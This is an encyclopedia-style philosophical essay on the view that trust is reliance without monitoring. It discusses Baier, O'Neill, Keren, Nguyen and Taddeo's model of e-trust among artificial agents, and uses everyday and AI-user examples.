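# Trust as Anti-Monitoring: Reliance Without Checking

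## What trust, reliance and monitoring mean

The anti-monitoring account is the philosophical view that to trust someone is to rely on them with little or no checking, so a person who checks more trusts less. Suppose two managers each need a market report by Friday, and each gives the job to an analyst. The first manager reads every draft, recalculates the figures and sends back corrections. The second explains on Monday what he wants and does not look at the report until it is due. Both depend on their analyst, and both may lose a client if the report is bad. On the anti-monitoring account, the second manager trusts his analyst, while the first trusts the other analyst much less or not at all.

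People seem to judge everyday cases the same way. Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, describes a person who double-checks all of their accountant's calculations, and a parent who claims to trust a child to stop using the computer at midnight but installs an app that sends a log of the hours to the parent's phone. Most people would hesitate to call this trust. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò go further in *How much do you trust me?* (2023), making the inverse relation between trusting and monitoring central to their account of trust. They find the same intuition in earlier work by the philosophers Annette Baier, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Arnon Keren.

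The trustor is the one who relies, here the manager. The trustee is the person, institution or system the trustor relies on.

### Reliance

Philosophers use "rely" broadly. For Richard Holton (1994), to rely on something happening is to plan on it, or to work around the supposition that it will happen. Sanford Goldberg (2020) defined reliance more generally, saying that to rely on a person, an artefact or a natural process to do something is to "act on the supposition" that it will. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario 2025) quotes both definitions and adds examples. A traveller relies on the ticket seller to process a ticket in time for the train, a cook relies on the microwave door to open after two minutes, and a sailor relies on the tide to peak at 8.30 in the morning.

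A supposition is weaker than a belief. The second manager may have doubts about the analyst and still book the client for Friday afternoon, and the booking is enough for him to count as relying on her. The trustee doesn't have to know that someone is relying on them. Ferrario, following Goldberg, adds that people can rely on something without being aware of it, as most people rely on the floor.

Holton distinguished relying on a person from relying on an event. If I rely on you to stay where you are, I plan on your staying because you are motivated to stay, not just because you have no choice. A jailer who counts on a prisoner being in the cell tomorrow is relying on the lock rather than on the prisoner.

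People can also rely on something unwillingly. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the source of much of the modern discussion, Baier imagined a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to buy food may keep relying on the shop, with suspicion and anxiety, after they have stopped trusting it. *The Problem of Trust* similarly holds that reliance can be willing or forced, whereas trust involves a willingness to rely. So reliance is at most a part of trust, and the dispute is over what to add to it or take away.

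### Kant's neighbours and the extra factor

The standard argument that trust requires more than reliance comes from a sentence of Baier's about Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier wrote that if Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed his neighbours, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. She explained that they relied on him without trusting him because they depended only on his habits, whereas someone who trusts depends on the other person's goodwill.

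Later philosophers have kept the contrast but argued about the explanation. Some replace goodwill with a commitment or a moral obligation. These views all hold that trust involves reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's that nearly every survey now repeats. Any view of this form is an extra-factor account. Such accounts tend to narrow the range of things that one can trust. Karen Jones, for example, wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only things that have wills, among which she counted firms, government bodies and artificial agents (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*).

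The formula is widespread but not universal. According to *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, it is puzzling how trust could involve reliance at all, because reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. A tight deadline may give the manager an excellent reason to rely on the analyst, since nobody else is free, but it gives him no reason to trust her. Philosophers also use Baier's test somewhat loosely. They often cite her for the idea that trust, unlike reliance, is open to betrayal, but as *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out, her words were "betrayed, or at least let down". The milder phrase fits ordinary delegation much better. An analyst who hands in a careless report has let her manager down, but calling that a betrayal would be melodramatic.

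Kant's neighbours are a particular problem for the anti-monitoring account. They relied on him and presumably did not check on him. If trust were just reliance without checking, they would have trusted him completely, which is the conclusion Baier's example was meant to rule out.

Loi and colleagues answer by narrowing what counts as reliance. Their formal definition requires the trustor and the trustee to share a goal, and Kant did not intend to help his neighbours set their clocks. They call the neighbours' case "divergent" reliance and set it aside. In another of their examples, a sadistic manager assigns an employee a task he is confident she cannot do. He wants to humiliate her and has already given up on getting the task done, so he is only pretending to rely on her to do it.

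The restriction deals with the clock, but it also excludes the tide, which has no goals, so the resulting notion is narrower than Goldberg's. A defender of the extra-factor formula could also fairly ask whether a shared goal is itself an extra factor, even if a minimal one.

### Monitoring

Loi and colleagues take their definition of monitoring from a 2010 book on trust by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. Under this definition, the trustor acts to find out whether the trustee has carried out the action successfully, or whether some state of affairs has come about. The trustor also intervenes to deal with deviations and unforeseen events and to adjust the process. The first manager does both when he recalculates the figures and sends back corrections. Monitoring in this sense includes much of what people would ordinarily call control.

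Loi and colleagues add that monitoring must cost the trustor something, which makes it easier to measure. Their example is a supervisor who spends three hours a week on a doctoral student, time that can be priced using the supervisor's salary. Punishment can also count as monitoring. If the manager withholds a bonus after finding errors, that is monitoring as long as he does it himself, because of what he found, and at some cost to himself.

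Monitoring in this sense comes after the decision to rely, whereas vetting helps the trustor make that decision, for instance by reading the analyst's old reports or calling her last employer. Vetting changes how likely the trustor thinks success is, so Loi and colleagues count a track record towards the trustor's confidence rather than as monitoring. Separating the two makes sense because more vetting often goes with less monitoring. A hospital that has carefully checked a surgeon's record before hiring her does not assign a second surgeon to watch her operate.

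The distinction between monitoring and vetting is relative to a particular task. Loi and colleagues treat reliance as a single episode with one goal, which ends when the trustee reaches the goal or the trustor calls the job off. When the manager goes through this week's report line by line, he is monitoring this week's work. He is also gathering evidence about whether to give the analyst next week's work, so the same reading counts as vetting for that later episode.

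Concern for her reputation may also make the analyst work carefully, since word of a bad report would spread through the industry even if her manager did nothing. Loi and colleagues count this pressure as monitoring only if the trustor actively spends resources contributing to it in order to control the trustee, for instance by publishing feedback about the trustee's work. A manager who only benefits from the gossip is therefore not monitoring the analyst.

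This has an odd consequence in Baier's shop example. She wrote that customers who no longer trust the people around them not to tamper with the food may still rely on those people's fear of the newly appointed security guards. She considered this reliance without trust. But the guards do the monitoring, and a customer who simply fills a basket does none. If only the trustor's own monitoring counts, the anti-monitoring account seems to imply a high degree of trust where Baier saw none. The account could also count monitoring that others do on the trustor's behalf, but it would then lose its simple link to the trustor's own costs.

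### Baier's own account

Baier is usually classed as a goodwill theorist of trust, and in 1986 she was one. As a first approximation, she defined trust as accepting vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will. Not monitoring someone is only one way of being vulnerable to them, and Loi and colleagues remark that her earlier work did not make the absence of monitoring essential to trust.

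By 2013, she was describing trust in those terms in a commentary on the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Trust, she wrote, involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits" and leaving people to get on with their work. In her view, those who increase audits show decreasing trust and replace it with supervision, threats and sanctions.

The change came earlier than that commentary suggests. In an endnote to *The Possibility of Sustaining Trust* (1994), Baier referred to "my account of trusting as willingness not to control and monitor the trusted". The note is about trust in oneself, which seems to be a problem for this account because a person who needs no supervision from others might be supervising herself all the time. Baier thought the account would need some adapting to cover self-trust, but she also found support for it there. When we urge people to trust their own powers, we are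 often urging them to stop monitoring themselves, for example by relying on their memory and fingers to play a piece without the score.

Her wording in both places leaves room for some checking. Economising on audits means having few of them, and a manager who glances at one draft on Wednesday is still economising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry similarly allows that a trustor may try to reduce the risk by monitoring, and adds that "after a certain threshold perhaps" more monitoring means less trust. The slogan "trust is reliance without checking" doesn't specify where the threshold lies, or whether there is one.

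### Which kind of trust

Philosophers distinguish two-place trust (A trusts B), such as trusting a friend in general, from three-place trust (A trusts B to do X), such as trusting a friend to feed the cat. Gordon observes that each can grow out of the other, because a friend who reliably feeds the cat can earn general confidence, and general confidence leads people to entrust a friend with more tasks. The anti-monitoring account, as Loi and colleagues develop it, concerns three-place trust, which involves a definite task that can be checked.

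Even a definite task leaves the trustee some room for judgement, and a trustee can go wrong by doing too much. Baier gave the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if she means well, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted her with decorating the nursery.

Trusting someone to do a task also differs from trusting what someone says, which is trust in testimony and belongs largely to the theory of knowledge. Loi and colleagues exclude trust in testimony and deal only with what they call practical trust, trust in a trustee to reach a goal. In practice the two occur together. A car owner who hears from a mechanic that the car needs a lot of work, and does not ask for a second quote, believes what the mechanic says about the engine and then relies on the mechanic to repair it. This form of the anti-monitoring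 account covers only the owner's reliance on the mechanic for the repair.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust as an attitude of the trustor and trustworthiness as a property of the trustee. On its account, a trustworthy person is at least competent and willing to do what the trustor relies on them to do. Philosophers disagree about whether the person must also be willing for the right reasons, and this dispute parallels the one over the extra factor. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. The hands-off manager may have picked an analyst who makes up her figures, and the manager who reads every draft may be spending his evenings checking the work of someone who has never made a serious mistake.

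### Two disagreements

One disagreement is over whether unmonitored reliance is enough for trust. Suppose the second manager leaves his analyst alone out of laziness and has no particular opinion of her honesty or skill. Loi and colleagues would call this trust, because on their account the intention not to monitor need not rest on a belief that the trustee is trustworthy. Defenders of an extra-factor account would say that the manager is merely taking a chance, and that he trusts the analyst only if he also counts on her goodwill, her commitment, or some other factor, depending on the account.

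The other disagreement is over whether trust rules out checking. Suppose the first manager thinks his analyst is superb but reads her drafts anyway, because the contract with the client requires it. If checking is inherently incompatible with trust, he does not trust her with this report. Gordon doubts that the two are always incompatible, and argues that monitoring can sometimes help people trust each other again after a betrayal. Castelfranchi and Falcone, from whom the definition of monitoring comes, had already taken a mixed position in *Trust and control* (2000). They opposed control only to trust in the strict sense, which is trust in the other's own willingness and competence, and held that control can sometimes increase even that.

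Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. A philosopher could hold that nobody trusts while checking and that refraining from checking is not enough for trust. On that view, neither the lazy manager nor the admiring one trusts his analyst.

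## Trust as having reason not to check

Writers on trust have included monitoring in their definitions since at least the 1980s, but they have not all made the same claim about it. The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote in 1988, in a passage that Loi and colleagues quote, that people trust "before one can monitor" what others do. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, who edited the book containing Dasgupta's essay, defined trust in much the same way. On this view, people trust when they have to act before they can check. Someone who buys a used car in June can't yet see how it will start in January, so she has to form an expectation and act on it now. This doesn't imply that she would decline to check sooner if she could. She might gladly accept weekly inspections and still have trusted the dealer in June.

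In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". This makes the opportunity to check irrelevant. A manager who can open every draft may trust their analysts as much as one who can open none, if both are equally willing to be vulnerable. The definition also leaves open whether the manager with access uses it. Constant checking arguably removes the vulnerability, but it would then reduce trust only by reducing the risk, and a check that left the risk unchanged would not affect trust.

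Baier's 2013 remark about "economizing on monitoring" concerns a trustor who could check but chooses not to. Only this is the anti-monitoring account. Loi and colleagues cite Dasgupta and Mayer's group as indirect support for a constitutive link between trust and monitoring, but the support is weak, since one could accept either definition and still deny that checking lowers trust. Baier's later view differs from Dasgupta's when checking is impossible. Suppose the analyst is writing her report on a ship with no internet connection. Dasgupta's condition is met automatically, but on Baier's view, the manager's trust depends on whether he would ask for drafts if he could get them.

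Baier's move from vulnerability to supervision changed what counts against trust. Trust in her 1986 sense was compatible with a good deal of watching, as long as the person trusting remained somewhat vulnerable. A patient is still vulnerable to a surgeon when a colleague is watching, because the surgeon can do harm in a second. On Baier's later view, the watching itself counts against trust. She stated that view in reply to Onora O'Neill, who had made the supervision of professionals a public issue.

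### O'Neill on audit

In her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) asked whether a "revolution in accountability" was curing the loss of trust that British newspapers reported almost daily. The revolution brought targets, league tables, inspections and complaint procedures to schools, hospitals, universities and the police, and O'Neill thought it often made matters worse.

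Part of O'Neill's argument is a regress. Auditors check the accounts, but somebody has to trust the auditors, and another layer of inspection only moves the point where trust is needed. The rest concerns incentives. Officials choose performance indicators that are easy to measure, which are at best surrogates for good teaching or good medicine. Professionals respond to them anyway. A school picks the examination board with the easier papers, even if the syllabus is worse. A hospital concentrates on whichever procedures shorten its waiting list fastest, whatever the medical priorities. Lecturers publish too early because their department's funding depends on its research rating. The record-keeping also takes time away from patients and pupils. The public then blames the professionals for doing what the system rewarded. O'Neill feared that low morale might eventually turn into cynicism, which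 would give the public good grounds for mistrust.

Her evidence is uneven. She pointed out that reports of mistrust had grown in the same years as the audits, but she had also argued that such reports are worth little, because people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations and get cross when a hospital delays them. She used the polls only to judge the reforms by what they had promised, which is fair. The timing still can't show whether the audits caused the mistrust, since a government that thought it was losing the public's trust would have ordered more audits. Her argument from incentives is stronger, because badly chosen indicators distort the work whether or not trust has fallen.

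O'Neill still wanted institutions to be checked. Under what she called "intelligent accountability", they would have some freedom to govern themselves within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would account for their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence, and their reports would be less standardised and less detailed. She wanted individuals to check too. Well-placed trust, in her words, "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance". People ask questions, see whether others do what they said they would, and extend or reduce their trust accordingly.

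O'Neill objects to the consequences of audit, which better audits would avoid, while Baier's objection follows from what trust is and so applies to good audits too. Suppose an experienced inspector spends a week in a school, understands what the teachers are doing and doesn't distort their work. O'Neill could welcome the visit, but on Baier's view a government that keeps adding such visits is showing that it trusts the teachers less.

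Baier's remark doesn't explain why a trustor should hold back from checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on trust, as Loi and colleagues quote it, mentions refusing to monitor others out of respect for them. But people also hold back because they are busy or because cameras are expensive, and it would be strange if holding back for those reasons always counted as trust.

### Keren's argument

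In *Trust and Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren argued that trust depends on having a particular kind of reason not to check. He took the idea from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law who had used it to explain authority.

Most reasons are weighed against each other, as when rain is a reason to take the bus and the fare is a reason to walk. A preemptive reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, so it excludes them from the decision rather than outweighing them. Suppose two business partners take a dispute to an arbitrator. Her ruling gives each partner a reason to comply and a reason not to reopen the matter on its merits. The partner who lost may still think that he had the better arguments. Raz allowed that he can even go on thinking about them, provided that they make no difference to what he does.

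Keren's argument starts with trust in what people say. Suppose Sandy tells us something and asks us to take her word for it, and we believe her without looking further. It would be odd if she then complained that we should have considered all the other evidence first, and we would think she was withdrawing her request. Evelyn, by contrast, deliberately shows us very good evidence but doesn't ask us to take her word for anything. It wouldn't be odd for her to make the same complaint. Both women have given us evidence, so evidence alone doesn't explain the difference. Keren's explanation is that Sandy also claimed to give us a reason not to settle the question by weighing the rest of the evidence ourselves.

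A medical example supports this. Two doctors examine the same patient separately and then compare diagnoses. If they agree, both can be more confident. This mutual reliance works even though both know about it. Now suppose that each doctor forms an opinion only by trusting the other. Once one of them discovers this, she has no basis for her belief, because the colleague whose judgement she was borrowing had borrowed it from her. Keren argues that an account of trust as optimism, or as a belief in the other's competence, doesn't predict this result, since two people can be optimistic about each other. The result makes sense if trusting someone's judgement means setting one's own evidence aside.

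Keren then extends the claim from belief to action. Our main precaution against being wrong when we rely on a speaker is to weigh the other evidence, but when we rely on people to do things, we have other precautions, such as cameras, phone calls and unannounced visits. Keren borrows the social theorist Jon Elster's phrase that to trust is "to lower one's guard". On this view, reasons for trust are preemptive because they are reasons against acting on our reasons to take precautions.

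Keren's main example is a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a full till while she runs an errand, but first switches on the security camera to watch him. She may sincerely believe he is honest and feel warmly towards him, but according to Keren, she still doesn't really trust him not to steal. Belief and optimism are both compatible with taking every precaution, so neither can be the whole of trust.

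Trustors have reason to avoid acting in order to guard against a risk. A critic might reply that the camera example proves only that they must leave the camera off, for whatever reason, but Keren offers two counterexamples. An owner who is so nervous about her new employee that she forgets to switch on the camera doesn't trust the employee, even though the camera is off. And if an owner films the shop to make a training video, her employee has no complaint, even though the camera is on. Similarly, a parent who phones the babysitter just to say thank you isn't checking up on her. Neither the filming nor the phone call is a precaution, because an action is a precaution only if the person does it to guard against a risk.

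Keren argues that in trust, this reason must also come from a belief that the trustee is trustworthy, by which he means competent, well disposed and responsive to the trustor's dependence. He imagines a Captain Jones who orders his sergeant to act as if he trusted Private Smith. The sergeant respects the captain's authority, so he has a preemptive reason not to take precautions, and he obeys. But he does not trust Smith, because his reason comes from the captain, and he may even consider Smith a thief. Refusing to monitor people purely out of respect for them would presumably not count as trust either.

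Keren combines these conditions in what he calls a partial analysis, which leaves room for others. A person trusts someone to do something only if she believes that the other is trustworthy, takes that belief to give her a reason to rely on the other without precautions, and responds to that reason. Someone who has no opportunity to check can meet the last condition by being willing not to check if she could, so the manager whose analyst is at sea can still trust the analyst. Trust can also come in degrees, depending on how trustworthy the person thinks the other is, how sure she is of it, and which precautions she sees reason to forgo.

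On this analysis, Kant's neighbours merely relied on him, because nothing about Kant gave them a reason not to check another clock. His walk was evidence of the time, and they were free to weigh it against the church bell. Keren can therefore distinguish trust from reliance without requiring that Kant and his neighbours share a goal.

The analysis also explains why trust resists contrary evidence yet often doesn't survive a close look at its grounds. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not endure inspection of its roots, even when they are healthy. Philosophers who think of trust as an emotion can explain the resistance, but emotions usually survive inspection. A man who fears a small dog goes on fearing it while he reviews the evidence that it is harmless, and he doesn't cite his fear as a reason to ignore that evidence. But a parent at the theatre who has heard that the baby was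 crying may cite her trust in the babysitter as a reason to stop thinking about it. If trust involves a reason against taking precautions, and going back over the evidence is a precaution, then that reason explains both facts.

It is less clear why trust should fail to recover after checking. If the check shows that the trust was well founded, it ought to restore that trust and even strengthen it. Keren replies that trustworthy people respond partly to being trusted, so a trustee who sees that she is being checked may become less willing to come through, and the trustor can foresee this. This explains what happens when the trustee notices the checking, but it explains little about a husband who secretly goes over his wife's record and never mentions it.

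### A doubt outweighed and a doubt excluded

In the market report example, a colleague tells the manager that the analyst once mixed up two years of sales figures in a previous job. This gives the manager reason to put the chance of a serious error at 4 per cent. Such an error would cost him £5,000, so the expected loss is £200. Recalculating the figures himself would certainly catch any error but would take £300 worth of his time, so he decides not to check.

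In this case the manager considered the colleague's remark, but the reason not to check outweighed the doubt it raised. If the account doubles in value to £10,000, the expected loss rises to £400, and the manager will spend the afternoon recalculating even though his opinion of the analyst hasn't changed.

Another manager hears the same remark but believes that his analyst is careful, and will be especially careful because she knows he is depending on her. He sees this as a reason not to act on remarks of that kind. He makes no calculation, and he does nothing different when the account doubles, because his reason excludes the doubt from his decision about whether to check. He needn't think the remark is false, and he would repeat it if someone asked him whether the analyst had ever made a mistake.

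A preemptive reason not to check does not exclude every reason for checking. Keren says that preemptive reasons differ in scope and strength, and that very high stakes can make precautions seem rational even to someone confident of another person's trustworthiness. If the report could bankrupt the firm, the second manager may check it after all, and to that extent he does not trust the analyst. Proof that she had invented figures last month would instead undermine his belief that she is trustworthy, and with it his reason not to check.

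Neither manager checks the report, so anyone who measured trust by the amount of checking would score them equally. Keren would say that only the second manager's conduct shows trust. Baier's word "economizing", taken literally, fits the first manager better, since he is weighing the cost of checking. Loi and colleagues present Keren's account as closely related to their own, and both accounts contrast trust with monitoring, but they differ on a trustor who doesn't monitor the trustee because checking is expensive.

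Perhaps no one could tell exclusion from very heavy discounting. The second manager may give the remark a weight close to zero, so that it would count again if the account were ten times larger. Doubling the stakes once won't show which of the two the manager is doing. The case for exclusion depends more on how people justify themselves, and on complaints like the one Sandy can't make, than on what we can observe in a single decision not to check.

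### Trusting a climbing rope

In Keren's account, someone who trusts believes something about another agent. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2023) describes a form of trust that requires no such belief and can apply to things without minds. Nguyen defines trusting something to do its job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will.

The attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will work with a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. Nguyen modelled this on Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to be talked out of it. An occasional question doesn't destroy the attitude. If I trust a friend on film trivia and she gets a cast list wrong, I can question that answer and still accept the rest.

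A beginner on a climbing wall relies on the rope to save her life if she slips, and she may have read that modern ropes don't break in normal use. But she keeps testing it with her weight and telling herself that it will hold, so Nguyen says she doesn't fully trust it yet. In one training method, climbers jump off just above their last anchor point over and over until they are bored. They then stop paying attention to the rope and can think about the climb. This is consistent with deciding to trust a rope after inspecting it, because the questions come before the trust.

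Nguyen reports a similar change in the other direction. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on, he lost his trust in other drivers. He relied on them as much as before, and his estimate of the average driver's goodwill had not changed, but he could no longer stop wondering about them.

Someone who takes the unquestioning attitude can still be vigilant. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper that applies Nguyen's idea to AI systems, distinguishes vigilance from searching for signs of malfunction. A vigilant user is disposed to suspend the unquestioning attitude when such signs appear, and can trust the system in the meantime. A user who is actively looking for them does not trust it.

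Many philosophers would say that people rely on ropes but don't trust them, because a rope can't betray anyone. Nguyen replied that people do speak of betrayal by objects, and quoted an earthquake survivor who felt betrayed by the ground. He argues that we feel betrayed by things we have built into our own activity, much as we do by a failing memory. Steering that suddenly fails feels like a betrayal, while a collapsing bookshelf is just annoying. Even if the word is a metaphor, we still need to explain why people use it. In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, Tallant also argues that people do trust inanimate objects, against what he takes to be the orthodox view.

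Nguyen counts Keren among the philosophers who hold that trust is always directed at agents. A rope has no goodwill and can't respond to a climber's dependence, so it can't be trustworthy in Keren's sense, and the climber merely relies on it. Nguyen claims to describe only one form of trust among several, and he allows that a person might stop questioning someone precisely because she believes in that person's goodwill. Keren, by contrast, holds that nobody trusts without responding to preemptive reasons.

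Small children are a difficult case for Keren's account. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him, and Nguyen considers this as clear a case of trust as any. Yet the child has no reasons for his trust, let alone reasons that exclude other reasons. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) goes further and argues that the most basic trust is a stance that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs.

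The two accounts can differ even about adults. Suppose a shop owner has never thought about whether her employee might steal. If she would turn on the camera the first time a coin went missing, she doesn't trust him on either account, because she has no disposition to resist the question. Suppose instead that she would dismiss the missing coin without any view of his honesty to justify doing so. Nguyen would say that she trusts him, but Keren would say that she doesn't, because she sees no reason to leave the camera off.

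## Trust as a feature of reliance that saves effort

Keren and Nguyen both look for trust in the trustor's mind, though they disagree about what goes on there. Mariarosaria Taddeo, who works on the ethics of information, built her account around agents that have no minds. In *Defining Trust and E-Trust* (2009), she reviewed two decades of theories of trust and of "e-trust", meaning trust in digital environments, to prepare for a new approach, which she set out a year later in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*.

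E-trust includes people trusting a website's rating system, but Taddeo concentrates on artificial agents that trust each other. She defines an artificial agent as a computational system that interacts with its surroundings, adapts to them and acts on its own to reach its goals. Her main example is an electronic market in which buying programs negotiate with selling programs.

Taddeo starts with programs because they are simpler than people. People decide whom to trust on economic, emotional and other grounds, and the mixture changes with the circumstances. A program decides by criteria that its designer set, or that it learned by rules the designer set, so an observer can know exactly what the criteria are. She also assumes that her agents are fully rational, meaning that they have consistent preferences and always take the option they most prefer.

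### Choosing a partner by its record

A buying program rates each seller's trustworthiness by dividing the number of times the seller has succeeded at a similar task by the number of times it has tried. The program trusts only sellers that score above a threshold.

Suppose one seller has delivered 96 of 100 orders correctly, a second 45 of 50, and a third 140 of 200. Their scores are 0.96, 0.90 and 0.70. The designer can fix the threshold for trust, or the agents can derive it from the average score in the system. A rational agent gains nothing by trusting a partner that is riskier than doing the job itself, so if the buyer could obtain the goods unaided 80 per cent of the time, the threshold must be above 0.80. Taddeo also puts it above the average score, which here is about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.92, the buyer trusts only the first seller.

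The score applies to one kind of task, so a program that reliably collects data about a customer's purchases may still be bad at keeping the data private. The score also depends on a record, so these agents never trust a newcomer. Taddeo compares them to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who at first deal with each other without trust and come to trust each other as the results accumulate. But any agent in the system can consult the record, as shoppers consult ratings left by strangers, so a buyer can trust a seller it has never dealt with.

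This calculation ignores the number of attempts, so a seller with one success in one attempt scores 1.0 and beats the seller with 96 in 100. If every seller in the market had delivered exactly 99 orders out of 100, none would score above the average, and the buyers would trust nobody. The ratio also ignores what the trustor could win or lose, and a record good enough for printer paper may not be good enough for insulin. Loi and colleagues make this last objection and also call the threshold ad hoc.

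### What a second-order property is

Taddeo's most unusual claim is that trust is a second-order property of a relation between the buyer and the seller, in this case the purchase, and is not itself a relation between them.

Two people are playing a slow game of chess by post. The slowness is a feature of the game, not of the players, who may both think quickly, and it isn't a second activity alongside the chess. The game is a first-order relation between the players, so its slowness is a second-order property, meaning a property of a relation. Taddeo thinks trust is a property of a purchase in the same way. She writes this as T(P(A, B, g)), where P is A's purchase of some good g from B, and T is the trust that characterises the purchase.

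Logicians usually apply the term to relations in general. Being a sibling, for example, is symmetrical whoever the siblings are. But Taddeo's property belongs to particular dealings, because the same buyer can trust the seller in one purchase and not in the next.

She contrasts her view with one on which A and B stand in two relations at once, purchasing and trusting, written P(A, B, g) and T(A, B). She argues that the second formula leaves out the task, so it would imply that anyone who trusts a seller on eBay also trusts the seller to be a good lawyer or a good astronaut. This is a fair objection to two-place trust as an account of the purchase, but it doesn't apply to three-place trust. A philosopher who writes T(A, B, g), meaning that A trusts B to deliver g, avoids that implication and still treats trust as a relation between A and B.

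The better argument for the property view is that trust changes how the purchase goes, because a buyer that trusts the seller doesn't have to look for information about it before paying. Taddeo's definition requires that the trustor choose to reach its goal through the trustee's action and rationally select the trustee for its trustworthiness. The relation between them then minimises the trustor's "effort and commitment" in reaching the goal, and this property of the relation is e-trust.

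Taddeo says the trustor saves effort by neither doing the job itself nor supervising the agent that does. Only the saving on supervision distinguishes trust from other delegation. For example, a manager who recalculates every figure in his analyst's report still saves the effort of writing it, without trusting the analyst's figures.

### Trust and resources spent

The less time and energy a trustor uses on supervision, the more it trusts. These resources can be measured, at least for a program, so Taddeo proposes calculating the level of trust from them. If x is the level of resources the trustor uses, from 0 to 1, then the level of trust is y = (1 − 2x)³. A trustor that uses no resources has a trust level of 1. At x = 0.5 the trust level is 0, which Taddeo calls neutral, and for higher values of x it is negative, which she calls distrust. At x = 1 the trust level is −1, or complete distrust,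 and the trustor is supervising as hard as it can or has taken over the job.

The power of three represents everything else that affects trust, such as how urgent the task is and how dangerous the surroundings are. Taddeo allows other odd powers, and uses a higher power to represent a friendlier environment. Agents in such an environment have less to fear and supervise less, so any supervision should count more heavily against trust.

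| Resources used (x) | Trust with power 3 | Trust with power 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the upper half of the table, the values match what Taddeo intends. A buyer that uses a tenth of its resources on supervision trusts less in the friendly environment than in the ordinary one. In the lower half, the values are the opposite of what Taddeo intends. A buyer that uses three quarters of its resources on supervision should show more distrust in the friendly environment than in the ordinary one, but under the formula it shows less.

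The formula also doesn't fit the definition well. It leaves out the track record, so a buyer that never supervises anyone because of a programming error would get the top score, even though by the definition it doesn't trust anyone. Applying the formula only to agents that already meet the definition would avoid this, but then it could never give a negative number, because an agent that distrusts its partner hasn't selected that partner for its trustworthiness.

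Loi and colleagues add that Taddeo doesn't explain how to get a pure number from two things as different as supervision and belief. They still regard her model as the closest forerunner of their graded formula, which accounts for the trustor's possible gains and losses.

### From programs to people

The account needs a looser calculation when it is applied to people. Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo, in *The case of on-line trust*, allow that a trustor may judge others by feelings, social habits or religious beliefs, and that people differ in how much risk they will accept. They imagine two rice traders at the end of the eighteenth century who have never met and deal only by letter. After some years of good business, the seller ships the rice before the money arrives, and the buyer pays without checking the rice's quality. They trade as before, but with less effort on both sides.

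For a human example, Taddeo describes two bank customers. One has read reviews of her bank, got a good impression from a member of staff and seen that it has paid all her bills so far. The other picked his bank at random without asking whether it was any good, because he mainly wants to avoid thinking about his bills. Taddeo says both trust their banks, and she offers a more general definition to cover them. Under this definition, if the trustor considers the trustee trustworthy and achieves a goal through the trustee's action, the relation has the property of being advantageous to the trustor, and this property is trust.

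"Advantageous" has to mean something like "saving trouble" here. If it meant that things turn out well, a customer whose bank lost his money would never have trusted it. The careless customer is a harder case. Taddeo says that he assesses the bank's trustworthiness differently from the other customer, but she also says he would rather take a high risk than bother with the question. It's hard to see how he considers the bank trustworthy, and if he doesn't, her general definition excludes him.

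### Simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (*In AI We Trust Incrementally*, 2019) distinguish not checking on a trustee from believing that the trustee is trustworthy. They object to Taddeo's description of trustworthiness as a guarantee that the trustee will perform unsupervised, because people seldom have a guarantee. People usually have some confidence but not certainty, and sometimes they trust instinctively, with no belief about trustworthiness at all.

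Their model begins with simple trust. A person simply trusts someone to do something if she is willing to rely on them to do it and plans to do so without gathering or processing any further information about whether they can. For example, a tourist who doesn't speak the language asks a stranger the way to her hotel and follows his hand gestures. She doesn't know whether he knows the town, and she has no way to find out.

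The second element, reflective trust, is the belief that someone is trustworthy. A person can hold this belief and still keep checking. Ferrario and colleagues describe two co-workers whose countries have been at war. Each has concluded from their work together that the other deserves trust, but neither can overcome an instinctive suspicion.

Paradigmatic trust combines the belief with the willingness not to check, and the three philosophers suspect it is what most people mean by trust. For example, Alyssa, a project manager, asks Bob, the head of a team of consultants, to describe some new product features for a meeting. She believes he will do it well because he has done such work well before. Her company may have vetted his team thoroughly in the past, but she doesn't check on him during this task.

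A person can have different kinds of trust in the same AI system. Diana is a data scientist on Bob's team who helped design a system that makes predictions about a company's customers. She understands how it works and sees no need for more tests, so she has paradigmatic trust in it to make reliable predictions. She also relies on it to help the company reach its business goals, but her trust in it for that purpose is simple, because she doesn't know the business well enough to have an opinion on whether it will help, and it isn't her job to form one. Ferrario and colleagues suggest, as a psychological hypothesis, that some of the system's end users have simple trust in it for both purposes.

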